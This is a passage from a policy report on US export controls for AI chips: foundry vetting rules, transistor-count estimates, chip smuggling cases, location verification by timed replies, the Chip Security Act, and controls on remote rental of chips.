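A designer's status also affects where a controlled chip can easily be sent during production. A license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets private companies develop, produce or store controlled chips they receive without a license, if neither the company nor its parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS kept this exception in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. For chips under 3A090.a, the exception applies only if the designer is approved or authorized, so a company with neither status could have trouble sending its dies to a packager in a country where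 a license is necessary, even if the finished accelerators are for a data center in Texas.

### Estimating transistors from the area of a die

A foundry does not need to count transistors one by one or open the design file. The rule gives it a formula:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × area of the die

Transistor density is how many transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. The foundry knows both this density and the die's area from its own production. A designer cannot lower the result by claiming to have left part of the die empty, because the formula uses the density the process can achieve, whatever the design contains. For a package with several dies, the foundry or packager adds up the estimates for each die.

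| Finished package | Estimated transistors | Under 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| One 200 mm² die at 130 million per mm² | 26 billion | Yes |
| Two of the same dies | 52 billion | No |
| One 240 mm² die at 130 million per mm² | 31.2 billion | No, though it could pass in 2027 without HBM |
| One Ascend 910B logic die, about 665 mm² at 90 million per mm² | about 60 billion | No |

The last row uses 130 million transistors per square millimeter, a commonly quoted density for TSMC's 7-nanometer process. At that density, a package reaches the 30-billion-transistor limit with about 231 square millimeters of silicon.

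The two-die example shows why the rule applies to the finished package. A 200-square-millimeter die passes by itself, but a customer that receives bare dies can combine them afterward. If the dies go to a packager that BIS has not approved, nobody can give the confirmation, so the presumption stands. Sophgo would have failed all three tests because it was a Chinese company, it took unpackaged dies, and each die was about twice the limit.

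The estimate will sometimes catch chips that have nothing to do with AI. A large laptop processor can have more than 30 billion transistors, so its designer has to be approved or authorized. The estimate can also miss chips that are used for AI. BIS considers it very unlikely that a package below the limit is an advanced AI chip. But like TPP, the test applies to one package at a time, so a buyer could still link thousands of less powerful chips.

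### Reports and customer vetting

A foundry that makes 3A090.a chips for an authorized designer must report to BIS every quarter. The report identifies the designer and lists the products, their model numbers if the foundry knows them, and the quantity sold. The first report was due on May 31, 2025, and covered the three months to April 30.

The foundry also has to complete a vetting form. It covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party to the deal appears on US screening lists, and whether the order has odd features, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. If an answer raises a concern that the foundry cannot resolve, it must investigate further before going ahead.

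Foundries file these quarterly reports only for authorized designers. Nearly all the companies with large custom chip programs are approved designers instead, so by default BIS receives regular production figures for a Taiwanese startup's accelerator but none for Google's TPU. BIS can also require reports for an approved company that raises security concerns. Because the reports come straight from the factory, they could be an excellent record of how many custom chips exist if they covered approved designers too.

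BIS has a reasonable explanation for this. It wanted the reports to provide information about companies it had not yet vetted, and it was trying to prevent diversion to China rather than count American computing power. An overseer that wanted such a count would have to ask for the same information about approved designers.

### The approved list

The original list of approved designers has 33 names, including Nvidia and AMD. It also includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, which have their own chips, and the design-services firms Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Some names are less obvious, such as Boeing, Honeywell and the payments company Block. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and neither is Alchip, which helps Amazon with its Trainium chips.

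An interagency committee chose the companies after reviewing their export-control records, ownership, headquarters locations and volume of chip trade. A new applicant must have designed or packaged chips or have credible plans to do so. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot apply, because BIS believes such a company could come under pressure to mislead the foundry.

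In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS estimates that extra time to apply will bring in 75 more requests and add 20 unnamed designers to the approved list.

### Who designed OpenAI's chip?

OpenAI is developing its chip with Broadcom, and only Broadcom was on the original list. The 2025 rule added five definitions to the export regulations, including one for "front-end fabricator" (a foundry), but none for "designer". It is therefore unclear whose status TSMC should check when two companies design a chip together.

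If Broadcom counts as the designer, TSMC can rely on Broadcom's approval and does not have to file quarterly reports. If OpenAI counts as the designer, it needs its own status. As an American company, it should be able to become authorized by agreeing to the reporting, at least until the end of 2026. TSMC would then have to vet OpenAI and tell BIS every three months how many chips it had sold.

Broadcom has a good practical claim to count as the designer. A design-services firm typically produces the final layout, books the production and knows enough about the chip to state its performance. BIS also keeps companies that do no design or packaging work off the list because they cannot vouch for chips they did not design. But in the Sophgo case, the company that brought the design to TSMC had not created it. If "designer" means whoever places the order, a foundry can check the designer carefully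 and still miss the company that created the design. A cautious foundry could ask both companies for statements.

The answer makes little difference to whether OpenAI can put the chips in American data centers. It could matter more for ByteDance, which press reports say also works with Broadcom. ByteDance cannot become approved or authorized because its parent is Chinese. If Broadcom counts as the designer of a ByteDance chip, TSMC can accept Broadcom's performance figures. A chip above the 3A090 thresholds would still need a license because of who receives it, but the control would depend on Broadcom's figures being right. Broadcom has strong reasons to get them right, since it could face heavy fines and lose its place on the list.

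### A deadline moved and a rule in doubt

BIS intended authorized status to be temporary. Under the original rule, designers in Taiwan and the allied countries could use it without applying for approval until April 13, 2026. After that date, a company would have to apply and would remain authorized for only 180 days from its application. Days before the deadline, BIS moved it to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

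A company that applies on the last day will keep its authorized status until late June 2027. If BIS has not approved its application by then, the company can instead rely on a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager, but a large accelerator has too many transistors to pass.

Members of Congress argued about whether the rule still had any force. The presumption relied on a worldwide license requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. A foundry could therefore have concluded that it no longer needed a license to ship bare dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

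John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, raised this in his letter to BIS of August 6, 2026. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance saying that the requirement still applied to foundries or rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate requirement for them. He added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. The risks he described were therefore mostly future ones, including that a foundry might use the confusion as a defense in an enforcement case.

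Alper reported for Reuters that other Republicans had similar complaints. Senator Jim Banks co-wrote a letter in June urging tighter rules to stop contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for the overseas units of Chinese companies. In July, Representative Bill Huizenga sharply criticized Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. BIS had issued guidance on May 31 confirming that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licenses for advanced chips. Moolenaar welcomed the guidance but wanted the same clarity about foundries.

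### The November 2026 cut

The rule of November 19, 2026, made it harder for designers in certain countries to overcome the presumption. According to the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews (2026), a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The designer itself must be approved or authorized. Authorized status is only for Taiwan and the allied groups, so companies headquartered in those five countries must be on the approved list.

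According to ETNews, the change is aimed at Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia. Such a company could split an AI processor into dies that each stay under the transistor limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

Legitimate companies will bear some of the burden. For example, a Malaysian firm that designed a networking chip with 5 billion transistors could previously have relied on an approved packager's count to show that the chip was far below the limit. Now the firm must get itself approved by BIS, or the foundry must obtain a license. ETNews says that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the old routes. It also reports concern about lost business in South Korea, where six of the 24 approved packagers are based.

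The November rule may also have created a gap. It withdrew the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS says the tighter presumption applies to designers in places already subject to a license requirement. A front company in Europe would therefore seem to face a lighter check than one in Singapore. The foundry would still need a license if the company's ultimate parent were Chinese, but it would first have to find out who the parent is.

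### Front companies and false statements

Sophgo was openly Chinese, but a more careful smuggler would use a company in Taiwan or an allied country. Until December 31, 2026, such a company can become authorized without prior review by BIS. It has to agree to the reporting and pass the foundry's vetting, but a new company with no history will not be on a screening list. BIS will see its name in a quarterly report, up to four months after the first sale. Extending the deadline kept this route open for more than eight extra months.

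Huawei may still be getting some chips through shell companies. SemiAnalysis suggested in 2025 that TSMC was making data center CPUs and networking chips for Huawei this way, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. This is an analyst's inference, and it concerns supporting chips rather than AI accelerators. TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips stay out of China, Tom's Hardware reports.

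Lying about the chip is harder than lying about the customer, at least when the foundry or packager does the counting, because the chip's area and manufacturing process are physical facts that the foundry controls. But when the designer is approved, the foundry relies on the designer's own performance figures. Google and Amazon have little to gain from understating these, since they can already deploy powerful chips in most of the places they want to.

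A design-services firm seems a more likely weak point. A front company could hire an approved firm to develop an accelerator, and the firm might describe the chip's performance correctly but be wrong about who will use it. TSMC would see a trusted name on the order, and the design firm would have to check the real customer while that customer was paying it. As more companies commission their own chips, design-services firms will have to do more of this checking.

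### Foundries that serve Chinese developers

These checks can stop a chip only if its foundry cooperates. SMIC makes Huawei's newer processors in China. Its factories contain American equipment, which may give BIS a legal claim over the chips, but SMIC will not vet Huawei for the US government.

SMIC has less advanced equipment than TSMC, and this has affected Huawei's designs. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that work. The chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially as its area grows. Assuming 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a simple formula gives a yield of 26% at 665 square millimeters and 45% at 400.

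Poor yield has not kept SMIC from producing in volume. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. According to a digest of the report, it put that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A single-digit percentage of that capacity would be enough for more than a million dies. Huawei is also building its own factories, which SiCarrier operates. These production figures are forecasts from a model, and SMIC's yields are uncertain.

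SemiAnalysis considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a tighter limit on Huawei's production than dies. China had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for roughly 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors, and 11.4 million of those stacks came from Samsung. BIS placed controls on HBM in December 2024. If the forecasts are right, those controls may now limit Huawei's production more than anything TSMC does. Denying Huawei access to TSMC is still useful because it forces the company to rely on a less mature process with smaller dies.

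### Developers with their own factories

An AI developer could also avoid outside foundries by building its own factory. Elon Musk told Tesla shareholders in November 2025 that the company would probably have to build a very large one, which he called a "terafab", to get enough chips. A leading-edge factory takes years to build and equip, so such a plan would not move much production away from TSMC for some time.

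Under the foundry rule, BIS describes a front-end fabricator as a company that makes chips designed by another party. A Tesla factory making Tesla's own chips would seem to fall outside that description, although it would count as a foundry if it made chips for SpaceX, Musk's other large company. Tesla was on the original approved list, so the presumption would not be much of an obstacle in either case.

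An American factory would remain subject to US law, and BIS would still control exports of its chips. But if one group of companies designed, made and ran the chips, there would be no independent record of production, because the figures would come from the same group as all the other information. At present, TSMC knows how many wafers it has made for a custom chip program and can report that number independently of the program's owner. Intel already designs and manufactures its own processors, but it sells most of them to other companies, which have records of what they bought.

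### How strong the checkpoint is

Most custom chips are still made by one foundry, TSMC, which is the best argument for checking them there. Google can change its design-services firm and Amazon can move its chips between countries, but neither has an easy alternative to TSMC. A government can therefore get information about many competing programs from one company. TSMC also measures die area and counts wafers, which a designer cannot easily disguise, before the chips are spread across data centers. For a chip that nobody sells, there may be no other independent production record. This record could also serve as evidence under an international agreement.

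Relying on one company also makes its mistakes more damaging. Smugglers who divert Nvidia chips have to move them through many resellers and shipments, but Sophgo had to convince only one supplier, TSMC, to obtain at least 2 million dies. TSMC's own controls missed the problem until an outside laboratory opened a Huawei product.

The 2025 rule makes a simple repeat of the Sophgo scheme much less likely, because an openly Chinese designer can no longer collect large unpackaged dies based only on its own description of them. The foundry therefore seems to be the strongest checkpoint for stopping a restricted company from having advanced chips made outside China. It is less useful against Chinese production, and it doesn't yet help with counting the chips of trusted American companies, because BIS does not routinely ask for those numbers.

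BIS could fix that last problem with fairly little extra work by extending the quarterly reports to approved designers, since TSMC already keeps production records and files similar reports for other customers. Google and Amazon would have reason to object because their production volumes reveal their plans, and a leak would help competitors. BIS would need to keep the figures confidential, so foreign governments and outside researchers still would not see them.

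## Knowing where chips go after they leave the factory

The US government relies mostly on exporters and customers to tell it where chips are after they leave the factory. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Smugglers have used this gap to bring large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. Custom chips appear much harder to smuggle, largely because Google and Amazon have kept them in their own buildings, though both companies have now started placing some elsewhere.

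### How Nvidia chips reach China

A GPU may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the company that will use it, and someone can redirect it at each sale. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this chain in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). He adds that most of the chips are made outside the United States, so American law enforcement has few chances to intercept them.

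Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, describes a typical scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at once. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) of C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks using trade and company records, found another route, with restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through purchases by universities.

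Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate that Tavenner cites. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling nobody has detected. Indictments and journalists have exposed a little over ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if half of all smuggling is undetected, and ten times the minimum if 90% is.

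Nobody seriously disputes any longer that AI chips are smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, however, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to taking part in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs.

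The two largest known cases involve allegations that no court has yet tested in public:

- **Super Micro.** In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people tied to this American server maker, including one of its founders. They allege that the three sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, knowing that many would go on to China, and that they set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.
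- **Megaspeed.** US authorities are investigating whether this Singapore-based cloud company, a large Nvidia customer, smuggled GPUs into China. Kondi examines the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny, a description that fits Megaspeed. An importer can also rent its chips to Chinese customers without moving them, so large purchases don't prove diversion.

If the Super Micro allegations are true, inspectors could have visited the right building, counted the right number of machines, and still missed the diversion. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters story cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once somebody unpacks the server.

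### Why a custom chip is harder to divert

No public indictment or press investigation appears to document the smuggling of TPU or Trainium chips. The nearest case is Sophgo's, which concerned who had ordered the dies and did not involve the theft or resale of another company's custom chips.

A smuggler would have trouble finding a buyer for TPUs. H100s are easier to sell because a stolen one works in an ordinary server and thousands of engineers know how to program it. Vendors have sold H100s openly at a market in Shenzhen. There is no comparable trade in TPUs, so a seller would have no reference price and few customers able to test the chips.

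Software is another obstacle. Some of the programs for writing AI models on TPUs are public, but Google controls much of the lower-level software that starts the chips, connects them and works around failures. A buyer in China would have to obtain that software or write a replacement, and would get no support or updates from Google.

The hardware is also awkward to use in small quantities. Google installs Ironwood in liquid-cooled racks of 64 chips and joins the racks through optical switches. A thief who took one board would have a few chips without most of the network that makes them valuable. Nvidia's older eight-GPU servers are much easier to move and resell, but Google's advantage is shrinking because Nvidia now sells many of its newest GPUs in liquid-cooled racks of 72.

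Google and Amazon have a commercial reason to know where their chips are. Their software assigns work to each machine, so a missing rack would show up as lost capacity. A reseller who diverts a GPU is paid for it, but Google would lose a chip it could use or rent out.

These obstacles are strongest against people who want to sell chips for profit. A government that wanted to study Google's design might need only a few chips and no working software. Because Google keeps the inventory, outsiders might not hear about a small theft unless Google reported it.

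### Custom chips in other companies' buildings

The best-documented TPUs outside Google's own data centers are the roughly 400,000 Ironwood chips that Anthropic is buying. According to SemiAnalysis, Broadcom sells the finished racks to Anthropic, and a cloud company called Fluidstack installs, tests and maintains them. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which began as bitcoin miners, supply the buildings. Five companies therefore supply, own, maintain or house these chips, compared with two when Broadcom delivers TPUs to Google's own data centers.

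Amazon keeps more control under its AI Factories program, announced in December 2025. The customer supplies the building and electricity, and Amazon installs and runs the equipment, which can include Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. Amazon and the Saudi company Humain have planned such a site in Riyadh with up to 150,000 accelerators of both types.

| Arrangement | Who controls the chips | Who else has access to the hardware |
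|---|---|---|
| TPUs in Google's own data centers | Google | Google's contractors |
| TPUs that Anthropic buys | Anthropic | Fluidstack and the owners of the buildings |
| TPU systems that Anthropic leases through Broadcom | Anthropic uses them under the lease | Depends on the site |
| Trainium in an Amazon AI Factory | Amazon runs them for one customer | The customer, which supplies the building |

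The new arrangements weaken some protections more than others. Once another company buys a rack, Google's inventory no longer covers it, so BIS would have to ask the buyer where it is. Customers also need working software, documentation and spare parts outside Google, and these would help a smuggler. If many companies own TPUs, some will eventually want to sell used ones, and a resale market could develop.

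That has not happened yet. Anthropic needs all the computing power it can get, and its racks are too large and specialized to go missing easily. An American AI developer with its own chips in Texas or New York poses a very different risk from a new distributor in Malaysia. The risk would rise if Google sold TPUs through resellers or to many small cloud companies abroad, because that is how Nvidia's chips go missing.

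### Timing a chip's replies

Researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location without trusting its owner. Satellite positioning works poorly because the signals rarely get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time of the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

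maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but making it seem closer is much harder because the signal would have to travel faster.

Suppose a company has permission to keep a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip replies to the landmark in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometers of it. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds.

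A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have moved, but the network may also be busy or the cable route indirect. The landmark therefore repeats the test many times and uses the fastest reply. Adding landmarks in other cities narrows the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

A cautious checker would assume that signals can travel faster than 200 kilometers per millisecond. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300, so a smuggler with a direct radio link could answer sooner than fiber allows. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. A reply from Shenzhen to Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the example above still works.

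CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would require a round trip of only about 0.3 milliseconds. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance from the landmark, so a reliable test near a border needs a landmark close to the chip. For example, a landmark in Hanoi, about 140 kilometers from China, would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not across the border. Signing the number also takes time, which the checker can subtract only if it is sure that the chip cannot sign any faster.

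The method can fail even though no signal travels faster than light. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could copy it to a computer near the landmark, and that computer could reply in place of a chip in China. A smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected from the internet. The missing replies would alert investigators, but the chip would still work.

Location verification is best at producing leads. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed replies, a form of geolocation, met their standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results.

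The comparison might be different for a company like Google. Inspecting GPUs is expensive partly because they are spread among many owners and sites. Google keeps thousands of TPUs in one hall, so an inspector could check a lot of computing power in one visit. Timed replies also need independent landmarks. In a demonstration with Nvidia's H100, researchers used servers from Google's cloud as landmarks, which is reasonable for checking another company's GPUs. If BIS used the same servers to check TPUs, it would be relying on Google for both the chip's reply and the measurement of how long the reply took.

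### How far Nvidia has got

Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It shows customers where their GPUs are, tracks hardware faults and checks the chips' integrity with signed messages. It also uses communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to visit some sites.

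The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's chips amounted to more than 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tool probably covers only a few percent of them. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which models it covers or what happens to customers that refuse. It also cites a report that Nvidia supports the signed messages only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. If so, the tool would not run the signed check on the H100s and H200s that smugglers have been moving for years, although researchers have shown that the H100 can perform one.

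Judging by what is public, Nvidia is still ahead of the makers of custom chips in tracking where chips go. Google and Amazon track their own machines for business reasons, but their internal inventories don't let outsiders verify where the chips are.

### A tested mechanism for each design

Some parts of a location system can serve any chip. The same landmarks, messages and distance formula would work for a GPU, a TPU or a Trainium chip.

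The part inside the chip has to be tested for each design. Testers need to know whether the key is in the accelerator or in the server next to it, because a thief could remove the accelerator and leave the server behind. They also need to measure how long signing takes and try to extract the key or alter the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The H100 demonstration is good evidence that the method works on an H100, but little evidence that Ironwood can protect a key or answer quickly enough.

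James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location tracking. An overseer cannot assume the same about every custom chip. A laboratory can also buy a GPU and test its security by attacking it without asking Nvidia, but it needs the owner's cooperation to test a chip that isn't sold.

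Several companies are developing new accelerators, so the number of tests could grow quickly. Broadcom and Marvell, which help design most custom AI chips, could reduce the work by building one tested security component into many of them. Testers would then mainly have to check how each chip uses that component. But a flaw in it would affect several companies at once.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

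Congress is close to requiring location checks by law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. Its first text covered every chip classified under ECCN 3A090 or related entries, and computers containing such chips. Because coverage depends on a chip's classification, that text would apply to Ironwood and Trainium3 as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

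The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main provisions and compares them with the original.

| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification fitted to the product | Several options, including periodic audits or inventories |
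| When someone must report to BIS | On credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | The Commerce Secretary must do so if the study supports them | The Secretary may do so |

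Under the March text, the Commerce Department would decide which methods to accept. These could include inspections, statements by the company or timed replies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

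Rehman, who writes as a member of the public with no legal training, thinks the deadlines are far too long. If the Act passed in December 2026 with the March wording, the first mechanisms might not be in place until December 2027, and the stronger ones until about December 2030. She also objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, which would let an owner move chips before the auditors arrived. The Super Micro allegations make this a serious concern.

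The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Supporters had moved in July to add it and two other export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval they needed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so the Act's wording could differ from the March version. Both houses still had to pass the defense bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances looked good.

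### A company that exports only to itself

Like the licensing rules, the Act would cover a company's shipments to itself. Suppose Google ships a superpod of 9,216 Ironwood chips from Taiwan to its own data center in Singapore. It needs only to see that the required reports are filed, not a license, but the Act would still apply. Under the March text, Google would have to do the following:

1. Secure the chips with a mechanism that Commerce accepts, such as timed replies or a periodic inventory.
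2. Keep checking that the chips have not gone to a country of concern.
3. Investigate any chip that it cannot confirm, within a reasonable time for repairs.
4. Tell BIS if it still cannot account for the chip or finds signs of tampering.

The third step could involve a lot of routine work. If 1% of the chips were out of service on a given day, Google would have to account for about 92 in this superpod alone. Nearly all would probably be under repair, which Google should be able to confirm easily from its maintenance records.

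The inventory option is weaker for Google than for Nvidia's customers, because there may be no seller's records showing how many TPUs went to Singapore. Commerce could solve this by requiring an outside auditor or independent landmarks, which would be sensible for any company that both exports and uses the chips.

The March text describes audits at the user's "approved destination", but Google needs no approval to send TPUs to an allied country like Ireland. Since the Act's main duty covers all exported chips, Commerce would probably apply that duty to Ireland anyway. The reporting duty in the original text had a larger gap, because it covered only people with a license or other authorization. A company that needed neither to ship to Ireland might not have had to report anything.

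The Act would not cover chips inside the United States, including Anthropic's TPUs in Texas and New York. If a thief took some of them abroad, they would have a location mechanism only if the maker had built one into every chip. The Hao Global case shows that smugglers operate from the United States. Chipmakers might find it simpler to include the mechanism in every chip, but the March text does not clearly require them to.

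### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main objection has been that the technology is unproven. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster concedes that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence that at least a basic version of tracking is feasible on its newer chips. The objection is stronger for a new custom chip that no outsider has tested.

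Critics also worry about security. In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton describes the required mechanisms as an attack surface, a set of points where an intruder could try to break in. He complains that attaching the Act to the defense bill has limited debate about this. Supporters say that timed replies don't require access to a customer's data or any ability to turn the chip off. The chip only has to sign a random number. This reduces the danger, but any firmware that answers outside messages can have bugs. The danger also depends on what Commerce requires later. The original text told the department to study ways of disabling illegally acquired chips, and a mechanism that could do this would be a much more attractive target for an attacker.

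Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports its location, however the reporting works. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the company's GPU for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would be a mistake. Critics could fairly answer that location verification requires neither, but a customer in Riyadh or Jakarta can't easily confirm what a chip's firmware does. Nvidia fears losing sales to Chinese rivals such as Huawei.

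This argument is weaker for custom chips that their owners don't sell. A foreign company that rents TPUs from Google already trusts Google with its data and its access to the hardware, so a location check adds little to what Google can see or do. If Google begins selling large numbers of TPUs abroad, it will face the same suspicion as Nvidia.

Cost is the least convincing objection to the simplest version of location verification, which uses only software on existing chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that such a system would be feasible and relatively cheap. It estimated that Nvidia's firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If a custom chip program had only 20,000 chips abroad, a $1 million update would add $50 per chip,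 which is small compared with the price of an AI accelerator.

Those estimates assume that the chip already has a suitable key. If it doesn't, its designer would have to add one in the next generation, and major changes to a chip usually take two to three years. Tracking also creates work for honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, calls the latest requirements "another hurdle" for vetted customers in Malaysia (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

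The strongest objection to location checks is that location alone reveals little about who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can still expose the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China through relabeled servers and shell companies that later vanish. They would be less useful for a TPU in Google's own Singapore data center, because theft is unlikely there and Google can rent the chip to a customer in another country without moving it.

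## Controlling who rents custom chips remotely

A company that wants to use a TPU or a Trainium chip usually has to rent it from Google or Amazon. Controls on shipments don't apply to the rental, because the chip isn't shipped to the customer.

A Chinese company that can't rent an Nvidia H200 may still be able to buy a smuggled one. No comparable trade in custom chips appears to exist, so a restricted company has almost no way to use them except by renting. Checking who rents custom chips therefore becomes more important as they provide more of the world's computing power.

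### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a customer who creates controlled technology on rented machines and downloads it abroad may be exporting, but the cloud company is not. Under the 2014 opinion, letting customers use software online is not an export either, as long as they don't download it.

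These opinions were replies to questions about particular services and date from before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud. After BIS restricted advanced chips in 2022, a Chinese developer that could not import H100s could generally still rent them in the United States or in any country where the chips needed no license.

### The control in force since November 2026

BIS left most of its old position in place. Its rule of November 19, 2026, does not make renting an export, but it adds a section to the regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, that requires a license to move a chip when the company moving it knows that certain customers will use it remotely.

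A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a restricted customer. A restricted customer is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The customer's own location makes no difference, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counts.

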